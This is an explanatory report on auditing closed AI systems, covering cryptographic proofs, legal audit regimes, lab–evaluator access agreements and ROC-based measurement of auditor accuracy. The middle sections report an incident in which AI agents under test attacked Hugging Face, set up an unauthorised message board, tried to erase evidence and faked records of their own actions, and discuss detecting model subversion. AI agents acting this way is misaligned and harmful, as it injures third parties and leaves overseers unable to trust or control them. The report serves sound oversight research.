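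*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that must not depend on trust in hardware, sampled proofs for heavy traffic, and enclaves where the parties trust the hardware. Providers also have reasons besides audits to develop enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents research on confidential inference as a way to protect its model weights and its users' data.

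### Why the auditor needs secrets too

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that work on auditors' access has focused on protecting the provider's secrets and neglected the auditor's. When an auditor tests a model through the provider's API, the provider can record every request. If those requests later enter the training data, even by accident, a good score no longer shows how the model handles new requests. A provider who knows the method or the metric can also prepare for it. Some tests, such as those for cyberattack skills, contain information that would be dangerous if leaked.

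Luck and colleagues show that an audit can mislead when the provider knows the test data. In their experiments, a model passed its audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. The cryptography worked as designed, but it certified the model's behavior only on the audit data. Six of the nine recent certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

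One proposed remedy is to use test data independent of the model and its training data. If the provider commits to the model before the auditor draws the test data, the auditor can safely reveal the requests, because the provider can no longer change the model. The auditor can't reuse those requests to test the next version.

Drawing 200 fresh requests doesn't help if the provider has had the whole pool for months, because it could have prepared the assistant for every request in the pool. The declaration would then be true of the pool but nearly worthless to users. The parties should therefore agree on how to collect requests, and the auditor should collect them only after the provider has committed. A public generator reduces the work of interactive proofs but undermines this safeguard, since the provider can use it to produce unlimited practice requests. Such practice does little harm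 if the generated requests closely resemble real ones.

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs in these schemes don't show how closely the generated requests resemble real ones. Let τ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* shows that the real failure rate can differ from the certified one by up to τ. At τ = 0.01, an assistant with a certified rate of 1% could fail on 2% of real requests. For a group that makes up a share β of the generated requests, the error can reach 2τ/(β − τ). At the same τ, if 5% of generated requests concern medicine, the medical failure rate could be wrong by up to 50 percentage points. Measuring τ is a separate statistical problem and may require a large sample.

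The proof also relies on an outside definition of failure. If a language model judges the replies, the provider can prove how many the judge marked as bad, but not that those grades were correct. The auditor still has to correct the count for the judge's mistakes.

Finally, users need to know that they are getting the committed model. Luck and colleagues describe a workflow in which the provider attaches a proof to every reply, using the commitment from the audit. With Sable, proving a random 1% of replies would add 41% to 50% to the computing time. If the provider secretly used another model for 5% of replies, 60 of these checks would expose it 95% of the time, provided it couldn't predict which replies it would have to prove. Without proofs on live replies, the auditor must rely on behavioural identity tests or an enclave that attests to each user's session. Either way, the commitment,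 like the declaration, has to cover the system prompt and the filters as well as the weights.

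## What are auditors of closed systems allowed to check today?

An auditor's access comes from a law or from an agreement with the provider, and both can limit what the auditor may ask and publish. In late 2026, laws that mandate audits still require little, and the auditors with the most access have it because a company chose to grant it.

### New York City's bias audit

The city has enforced Local Law 144's yearly bias audit since July 2023. It covers software that makes or substantially assists decisions about hiring and promotion. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The main result is the impact ratio:

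impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of the group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Here is an invented example:

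| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 300 | 75 | 25% | 0.83 |
| C | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.67 |

The auditor can work all this out from hiring records, without the weights or any queries to the tool. But the records usually come from the employer or the vendor, so the auditor has to trust that they are complete.

US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so Group C's result would attract attention. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has met the audit requirement, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law therefore specifies what to measure but doesn't define a declaration that the measurement could disprove. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of performing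 these audits, argues that an audit needs criteria precise enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous pass or fail.

Group C's ratio also depends on only 40 people. If the tool had selected two more of them, the ratio would have been 0.83. A 95% interval for the group's selection rate is about 9% to 36%, which gives impact ratios from 0.3 to 1.2 even if Group A's rate is exact. The published summary must give the number of applicants but doesn't need a margin of error.

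For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its software. Outsiders can't see how an employer decided, so they can't tell whether a missing document is a violation.

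The city's own checks appear to have missed many cases of non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were genuine and included the agency's one, the agency found about 6% of them.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

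In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. It was the best-known outside investigation of the year, and no law set its terms. The researchers had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

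METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers' own account, confirms these terms. Two of the three investigators were staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

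The investigators were not allowed to query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They also received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a board that the agents had set up without permission. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

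The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed, which OpenAI added. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI also chose the dates, leaving out earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

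OpenAI had the right to redact everything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions except where the report says so. More troublingly, METR admits in a footnote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings, but readers can't tell what a less accommodating investigator would have written.

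### What those terms let an investigator conclude

The investigators had good evidence that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Missing records are more likely to contain evidence of further activity than evidence against these findings.

They also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough data by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to a transcript. From this, they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is a useful check on completeness, but the sample is small. It supports a figure above 95%, with 95% confidence, only if at most one message was untraceable. The check also doesn't cover agents that communicated elsewhere, and METR found some that did.

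Findings that something didn't happen are weaker. Some agents aimed to erase evidence from their own transcripts, and METR saw none succeed. But a successful erasure might have left no trace, and METR acknowledges that it can't rule one out.

Without access to the main model, investigators had the most trouble answering questions about causes. Many ExploitGym tasks are accidentally impossible, and METR explains that this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. An investigator who could query the model might have given it only solvable tasks to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Without that experiment, the explanation is plausible but untested.

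METR has called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder, its proposal includes tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. The public could learn a good deal from the six-day investigation about how the attack unfolded, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

### What the law adds

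The attack didn't trigger a legal duty to report it. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report only "critical safety incidents", which mainly cover death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The state has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

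The European Commission has stronger powers under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task), or have independent experts do so, to investigate systemic risks or when the provider's documents aren't enough to judge compliance. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access.

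This power could give an evaluator more than query access without the provider's agreement, but it is for investigations and doesn't require regular audits of every model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, also complain that the Act offers little guidance on where in a system to audit, who should be involved and what they should assess. Researchers haven't settled those questions either. Nearly two thirds of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed on auditing whole AI systems proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one.

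Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. With annual audits, outsiders could at least compare results from year to year, and a register would show them who claims to be qualified.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies were already sharing some non-public material before the attack. OpenAI reports that outside groups have evaluated early versions of its models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also used five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of a risk report, and answers to more than two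 dozen questions.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it with "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving such access. The team has six members, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague.

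Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and only METR is in the top tier. The Reuters story *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, carried by NDTV, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The most detailed public terms are for Apollo Research, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and UA.News gives others in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

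| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | A narrow, agreed investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second tier at Anthropic | More information than the first tier | No employee-like access | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
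| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | As in the second tier |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, code and monitoring records | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff only | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

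Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes information about architecture. This could affect tests on a model's internals, because activations reveal some of that information.

At OpenAI, critics object mainly to the rules on talking to staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says conversations with employees help investigators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors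 can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, because an employee wouldn't normally need the company's permission to talk to most colleagues.

The agreements still allow work that the July investigators couldn't do. METR will be able to query intermediate versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It will also set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's work seems closer to consulting, because Goodfire will analyse models' internals mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

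Apollo's task comes closest to checking declared properties, because it will assess four stated claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

As published, these claims have no numerical limits. A single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim, but no sample of internal use could confirm it. The fourth claim is about a detection rate, so Apollo would need to know how often the reasoning has to be detectable before it could give a verdict. Testing that claim would measure how well observers can catch a misbehaving model, which reflects OpenAI's safeguards rather than Apollo's reliability.

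### Levels of assurance and the auditor's own errors

Arrangements this varied make it hard for outsiders to know how much confidence an audit deserves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which depend on what the auditor can see and how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
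|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Access deep enough for the auditor to take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
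| AAL-4 | Access deep enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the audit's level and scope, auditors could examine model internals, training processes, governance records and records of how the company allocates computing power, and could interview staff. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. The 200-request audit of the assistant would fall at the bottom of the scale, although its estimate of the failure rate has a calculable margin of error, unlike most conclusions drawn from interviews and documents.

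Readers can't tell from a higher level, or from the public terms of the other schemes, how often an auditor with that access reaches the wrong verdict. Local Law 144 requires auditors to be independent. The EU's AI Act requires its outside experts to be independent, competent and able to work accurately, but it doesn't require them to demonstrate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes understanding how evaluations can go wrong, a skill that could be measured. The Illinois and California measures include annual audits and a public register, which don't in themselves show that an auditor is accurate.

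*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* borrows the phrase "regress of mistrust" for the problem that an audit replaces the public's need to trust a company with a need to trust its auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Such a body could require auditors to prove their competence on systems whose faults it already knows.

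The Hugging Face investigation shows why that would be useful. METR had far too much material to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse the transcripts, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. One automated search looked for transcripts in which an agent had faked the record of its own actions. It found 96, about 7% of the total, but METR knew of several cases the search had missed, including one by the agent that founded the message board, so the true share is probably higher. To calculate the search's detection rate, METR would have needed a set of transcripts in which all the faked records were already known.

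## How is an observer's performance measured?

Medical imaging researchers have studied for decades how to measure detection rates and false-alarm rates, because a hospital needs to know how often doctors will find a tumour with a given scanner. Their method, task-based evaluation, works for anyone who must distinguish two kinds of case using imperfect data.

Asking experts whether images look good, instead of measuring what they find in them, can be misleading. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a study of liver scans that compared conventional images with images that AI software had reconstructed from low-dose scans. Three readers rated the AI images at 3.6 out of 5 on average, and the conventional ones at 3.4. But they found only 136 of 161 tumours in the AI images, compared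 with 159 in the conventional ones. The study can't show whether the software or the lower dose caused the difference. A thorough, well-written audit report can likewise contain the wrong verdict.

### Task, ensemble, observer and figure of merit

Barrett, Myers and colleagues (2015), in *Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose*, hold that the only rigorous way to define the quality of a medical image is by its medical goal. That takes four choices, each of which has a counterpart in an audit:

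| Part | In medical imaging | In the audit of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a tumour is present | Decide whether the failure rate exceeds 1% |
| Ensemble | Patients with and without tumours | Violators and compliant systems, with their failure rates |
| Observer | A radiologist or an algorithm | The auditor's way of turning 200 replies into a verdict |
| Figure of merit | A number for how well the observer does the task on that ensemble | The same |

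A score applies to all four parts together. Delfino and colleagues warn that researchers often don't know whether performance on one task carries over to another. An auditor who is good at checking failure rates may still be poor at detecting lies.

### Building an ROC curve

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Metz's *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* opens with the limitations of accuracy. If 5% of systems are violators, an auditor who passes every system without testing it is right 95% of the time. If compliant systems fail on 1% of requests and violators on 3%, an auditor who flags a system at 5 or more failures in 200 requests is right only 94% of the time.

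The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve avoids this by keeping the two kinds of system apart. Barrett and colleagues note that any observer who always reaches a verdict, and never tosses a coin, in effect computes one number from the data and compares it with a threshold. They call this number the test statistic. For the assistant it is the number of failures. Each threshold gives one point on the curve:

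| Flag at | False-alarm rate (assistants at 1%) | Detection rate (assistants at 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more failures | 86.6% | 99.8% |
| 2 or more | 59.5% | 98.4% |
| 3 or more | 32.3% | 94.1% |
| 4 or more | 14.2% | 85.3% |
| 5 or more | 5.2% | 71.9% |
| 6 or more | 1.6% | 55.7% |
| 7 or more | 0.4% | 39.4% |

If an auditor guessed, their detection and false-alarm rates would be equal at every threshold, so their curve would be a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. A perfect auditor's curve would rise straight to 100% detection with no false alarms, giving an area of 1.

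To find the area for the assistant, pick one violator and one compliant system at random and audit both. The violator has more failures 90.1% of the time, and the two tie 5.2% of the time. Counting a tie as half, the AUC is 0.901 + 0.026 = 0.927, or a little over 0.92. As a sum over the compliant system's possible failure counts k, the same calculation is

AUC = Σ P₀(k) × [P₁(more than k) + ½ P₁(k)]

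where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities for compliant systems and violators.

Swets (1988) argued in *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems* that ROC analysis gave the only available measure of accuracy unaffected by how common the signals are or how willing the observer is to report one. He used it to compare accuracy in medical imaging, weather forecasting, materials testing and information retrieval on one scale.

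The AUC depends on how difficult the cases are. If the violators fail on 2% of requests instead of 3%, the same auditor with 200 requests has an AUC of 0.79. If the violators stay at 3% but the compliant assistants fail on only 0.5%, the AUC is 0.98. A published AUC therefore means little unless the publisher says which systems were in the ensemble.

### Why no auditor can beat the likelihood ratio

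Could a cleverer rule get more out of the same 200 replies? The answer comes from the likelihood ratio,

Λ(g) = pr(g | H₁) / pr(g | H₀)

where g is everything the auditor observed, H₁ is the hypothesis that the system is a violator, and H₀ is the hypothesis that it complies. The ratio says how many times more probable the data are if the system is a violator. For k failures in 200 requests,

Λ(k) = (0.03/0.01)^k × (0.97/0.99)^(200 − k)

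These are the multipliers of the betting test, so the stake is a running likelihood ratio. The ratio is 0.48 for 3 failures, 1.5 for 4, 4.5 for 5 and 14 for 6.

The ideal observer uses Λ as its test statistic, and no other observer does better. If an auditor has to decide beforehand which results to flag, under a cap on the false-alarm rate, then flagging a result g uses up pr(g | H₀) of the cap and adds pr(g | H₁) to the detection rate. The auditor gets the most detection for a given cap by first flagging the results with the highest ratio of pr(g | H₁) to pr(g | H₀), which is Λ.

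Suppose a rival flags a different set of results with the same false-alarm rate. Let c be the ideal observer's threshold. The results that only the ideal observer flags have ratios above c, and those that only the rival flags have ratios of c or less. The two groups use up the same amount of the cap, so the ideal observer's group adds at least as much detection. This is true at every false-alarm rate, which means that no rival's ROC curve rises above the ideal observer's at any point. (When the results are whole numbers, the ideal observer may have to toss a coin at the threshold to use the cap exactly.)

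For the assistant, Λ increases with every extra failure, so counting failures is already the ideal strategy. This holds even if violators' failure rates differ, as long as every violator's rate is above 1% and no compliant system's is. But it assumes that the auditor records only whether each reply was good or bad. If the auditor also knows each request's topic and violators tend to fail on medical questions, the ideal observer gives medical failures more weight.

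In most real tasks, nobody can write down the likelihoods. *Constructing efficient channels for ideal observers using the conjugate gradient method* (Zhou, 2026) explains that exact solutions exist only for a few simple cases. This is because the data also depend on many nuisance parameters, which are unknown quantities that the auditor isn't asked about. In imaging, one example is the anatomy around a possible tumour. The ideal observer averages over every background anatomy that could have produced the image, and researchers approximate this average by random sampling.

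Processing the data can't improve the ideal observer's score. Barrett and colleagues show that a reversible step, such as turning a count into a percentage, leaves Λ unchanged, while an irreversible step can only lose information. But Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* that processing can make an image more useful to an ordinary observer who can't use all the information in it, which is why people remove noise from images. Similarly, a good summary of 70,000 agent messages may help an investigator who has six days, even though it contains less information than the messages.

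### The best linear observer

When Λ is out of reach, researchers often use the Hotelling observer. It multiplies each number in the data by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and it chooses the weights that separate the two kinds of case best. If g is the list of numbers, the weights (called the template) are

w = [½(K₀ + K₁)]⁻¹ Δg

Here Δg is the difference between the average violator's data and the average compliant system's data. K₀ and K₁ are covariance matrices, which record how much each number varies within a class and how the numbers vary together. The test statistic is t = wᵀg. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between its two class averages divided by its typical spread:

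SNR = (t̄₁ − t̄₀) / √(½σ₀² + ½σ₁²)

With the Hotelling template, SNR² = Δgᵀ[½(K₀ + K₁)]⁻¹Δg. If t has a normal distribution in both classes, then

AUC = Φ(SNR/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

An invented example shows what the matrix does. Suppose a grader scores the severity of each assistant's medical mistakes and, separately, of its other mistakes. Violators score 4 points higher on average for medical mistakes and the same for other mistakes. Each score has a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.5 because a strict grader raises both. The medical score alone has an SNR of 2 and an AUC of 0.92, while the sum of the two scores has an AUC of 0.79. The Hotelling weights are 4/3 and −2/3, which is equivalent to subtracting half of the other score from the medical score. This removes some of the effect of the grader's strictness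 and raises the AUC to 0.95, even though the other score alone can't be used to identify violators.

In the running example, the 200 replies are interchangeable, so the Hotelling observer gives them equal weight and counts failures. Its SNR is 2.03, for which the formula gives an AUC of 0.924. The exact AUC is slightly higher, at 0.927, because counts of rare failures aren't quite normally distributed.

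The Hotelling observer is equivalent to the ideal observer if the data are normally distributed with the same covariance in both classes. It can do badly when the fault might be anywhere. Barrett and colleagues explain that if a tumour can appear at any position, the average difference between the classes is spread thinly over the whole image, so the observer's template does little more than add up the pixels.

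The same can happen in an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 10 requests on each of 20 topics. Compliant assistants fail on 1% of requests in every topic. Violators fail on 41% in one topic, which varies by violator, and on 1% elsewhere, so their overall failure rate is 3%. The best linear rule counts all the failures, and flagging assistants with 5 or more catches 76% of violators with a 5.2% false-alarm rate. A nonlinear rule that flags an assistant when any single topic has 3 or more failures catches about 85% of violators with a 0.2% false-alarm rate.

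The other obstacle is the size of the covariance matrix. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a scan with about a million measurements, which gives a matrix with a trillion entries. An auditor who reads a model's activations has a smaller version of this problem. With 8,000 activations per reply and 100 labelled replies, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

A common remedy is to first compress the data into a few weighted sums, called channels, and then apply the Hotelling observer to them. Zhou builds channels from the successive steps of an algorithm that solves for the template without inverting the matrix. In simulations, these channels preserved more of the useful information than a standard alternative, especially when there were few training images.

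### Efficiency

An AUC of 0.79 could mean that the auditor is poor or that the evidence is. Comparison with the ideal observer tells these apart. To make it, convert each AUC back into a signal-to-noise ratio, d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), and compute

efficiency = (d of the observer / d of the ideal observer)²

The ratio is squared because d² grows in proportion to the number of independent observations. An observer with an efficiency of 50% needs about 200 requests to match the ideal observer's performance with 100.

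The auditor who counts failures has an efficiency of 100% in every version of the running example, including the one where violators fail on 2% of requests and the AUC is 0.79. Training that auditor would not raise the AUC; only more evidence would. If the efficiency were 20%, it would be worth looking for a better way to use the replies already collected.

The same comparison can measure how much information a step in the process loses. *Application of learned ideal observers for estimating task-based performance bounds* describes its use in imaging, where researchers compare the ideal observer's performance on a reconstructed image with its performance on the scanner's raw measurements. In an audit, the grading might lose information. For example, a language-model judge that catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly marks 2% of good ones as bad would lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.82, by the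 normal formula. The grading is then 42% efficient, so the 200 judged replies are about as informative as 84 perfectly graded ones.

Access limits even an ideal observer's score. With query access, the ideal observer makes the best possible use of the replies; with partial access, it does the same with both the replies and the activations. The difference between the two scores is the true value of the extra access for that task. Goyal and colleagues could only estimate this value, because they used trained probes instead of ideal observers.

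### Locating a fault and estimating a rate

An auditor can correctly flag a faulty system for the wrong reason. Suppose a system fails on medical questions, but the auditor flags it because of harmless replies about cooking. An ordinary ROC curve counts this as a success. The localisation ROC (LROC) curve counts a detection only if the observer also identifies the right location, within an agreed tolerance. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (Lin and Gifford, 2026) uses LROC curves for a task in which people and algorithms had to find a simulated lesion somewhere in a noisy image.

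The areas under an LROC curve and an ROC curve aren't comparable. If the auditor has to name one of 20 topics, guessing gives an area of 0.025 under the LROC curve, instead of 0.5 under the ROC curve. The LROC curve also reaches 100% only if the auditor locates every fault correctly.

LROC analysis assumes at most one fault per case. When cases can have any number of faults, researchers use the free-response ROC (FROC) curve. The observer marks as many suspicious places as it likes and gives each mark a confidence score. The curve plots the share of real faults marked against the average number of false marks per case, as the required confidence changes. Searching a large set of transcripts for faked records is a task of this kind. If two investigators mark the same 80% of the fakes, but one makes one false mark per hundred transcripts and the other makes thirty, a single verdict on the whole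 set would hide the difference.

Other audits have to produce a number. The usual figure of merit for an estimate is its mean squared error, which combines systematic error (bias) with random error (variance):

MSE = bias² + variance

With 200 random requests and perfect grading, the estimated failure rate is unbiased. Its typical error is 0.7 percentage points if the true rate is 1% and 1.2 points if it is 3%.

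Some quantities can't be estimated without bias, however much data there is. Every scanner misses certain patterns, so two objects that differ only in such a pattern produce the same average image. Barrett and colleagues call a quantity estimable only if it doesn't depend on these undetected differences. In the same sense, the failure rate that users experience is not estimable from the auditor's requests alone if the assistant may respond differently to the auditor than to users.

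The estimation ROC (EROC) curve measures an auditor who must both flag violators and estimate how bad each one is. It plots the average usefulness of the auditor's estimates across all violators instead of the detection rate, counting each missed violator as zero. The parties must first agree on how to score usefulness. Suppose the true rate is 3%, and an estimate scores 1 if it lies between 2% and 4% and 0 otherwise. Flagging at 5 or more failures then scores 57%, compared with a detection rate of 72%, because some violators have 9 or more failures in the sample, which leads the auditor to overstate the problem. An LROC curve is the special case in which the auditor estimates the fault's location.

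### Many auditors and many systems

These AUCs are calculated from known probabilities. In practice, researchers have to estimate an auditor's AUC from a limited number of test systems, and the estimate depends on which systems they use. With 20 violators and 20 compliant systems, the measured AUC of the auditor who counts failures would have a standard error of about 0.04, so it could plausibly be 0.85 or 0.98.

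Human auditors add a second source of variation, since some are better than others. If one auditor scores 0.90 with query access and another scores 0.95 with partial access, the difference may come from the access, the auditors or the systems each one saw. Multi-reader, multi-case analysis is the standard way to separate these in medical imaging. In the usual design, every auditor judges every system, and the variance of the average AUC splits into three parts:

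variance ≈ V_systems/N + V_auditors/R + V_both/(R × N)

N is the number of systems and R is the number of auditors. The first part arises because some sets of systems are harder for everyone, and the second because some auditors are better on all systems. The third arises because some systems are hard for particular auditors, and because an auditor may judge the same system differently on another day. Researchers estimate the parts by recomputing the AUC many times with some auditors or systems left out.

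Suppose that for one auditor and 40 systems the three parts are 0.0016, 0.0025 and 0.0009. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

| Auditors | Systems | Standard error of the average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 400 | 0.015 |

Going from 5 auditors to 50 barely helps when there are only 40 systems. In AI audits, researchers will be tempted to add auditors rather than systems, because a system with a known fault is expensive to make.

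To compare two kinds of access, researchers can have every auditor judge every system with both. The difficulty of the systems and the skill of the auditors then largely cancel out when the two sets of results are compared. Auditors must not remember a system from the first round, so radiologists in such studies usually wait several weeks between readings.

Researchers must also decide whether their conclusion covers only the auditors who took part or other auditors of the same kind. It extends to others only if the analysis includes the variation between auditors. Lin and Gifford's four human observers were volunteer students and faculty at one university, so no statistical method could extend their scores to radiologists.

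### What a flag or a pass is worth

Swets counted it as a strength that ROC analysis ignores how common the signals are. A user who reads that an assistant has failed its audit needs exactly that information. Suppose auditors apply the 5-failure rule to 1,000 assistants, of which 5% are violators that fail on 3% of requests. The others fail on 1%:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
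| Violators | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Compliant | 49 | 901 | 950 |
| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

The observer flags 85 assistants, of which 36 (about 42%) are violators. Of the 915 it passes, 14 (about 1.5%) are violators. The share of flags that are right would fall to 12% if 1% of assistants were violators, and rise to 93% if half were. The AUC would stay at 0.927 in both cases.

The flags are unreliable here partly because the example puts every compliant assistant at the limit. If the compliant assistants failed on 0.5% of requests, 91% of the flags would be right. To estimate how often flags are right, an auditor therefore needs to know how common violators are and how far below the limit the other assistants' failure rates fall. Providers of closed systems have little reason to publish either figure.

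A pass needs the same care. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate the "predictive value of pass", the probability that something is reliable given that it passed a partial check. Their subject is long AI-generated documents, in which a reviewer checks a random sample of the claims. If p is the prior probability that the document is reliable and q is the chance that an unreliable one passes, then

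predictive value of pass = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose half of all documents are reliable and the rest contain two false claims each. A reviewer who checks 5 claims and finds nothing wrong can be 82% confident that a document of 10 claims is reliable, but only 53% confident for one of 80. Padding an unreliable document with true statements therefore makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass less informative. Experiments agree closely with the formula behind these figures, which is unsurprising because they used random samples and known labels, as the formula assumes. The same problem affects auditors who spot-check a provider's long safety report.

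The formula assumes that a reliable document always passes. Compliant assistants sometimes fail their audits, so p has to be multiplied by their chance of passing, 94.8%, in both the numerator and the first term of the denominator. If 5% of assistants are violators, a pass then raises the probability of compliance from 95% to 98.5%. Under Bańka and Chudziak's rule, a pass justifies acceptance if this probability is at least L/(V + L), where V is the value of accepting something reliable and L is the loss from accepting something unreliable. If the loss is 99 times the value, the probability has to be at least 99%, so passing this audit isn't enough.

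### Two auditors with the same AUC

The AUC also averages over thresholds that no one would use. An auditor who flags 60% of compliant systems would soon be out of work, yet that part of the curve counts as much as any other. Consider two invented auditors:

- The first finds conclusive proof against 40% of violators and can only guess about all the other systems.
- The second finds conclusive proof of innocence for 40% of compliant systems and can only guess about the rest.

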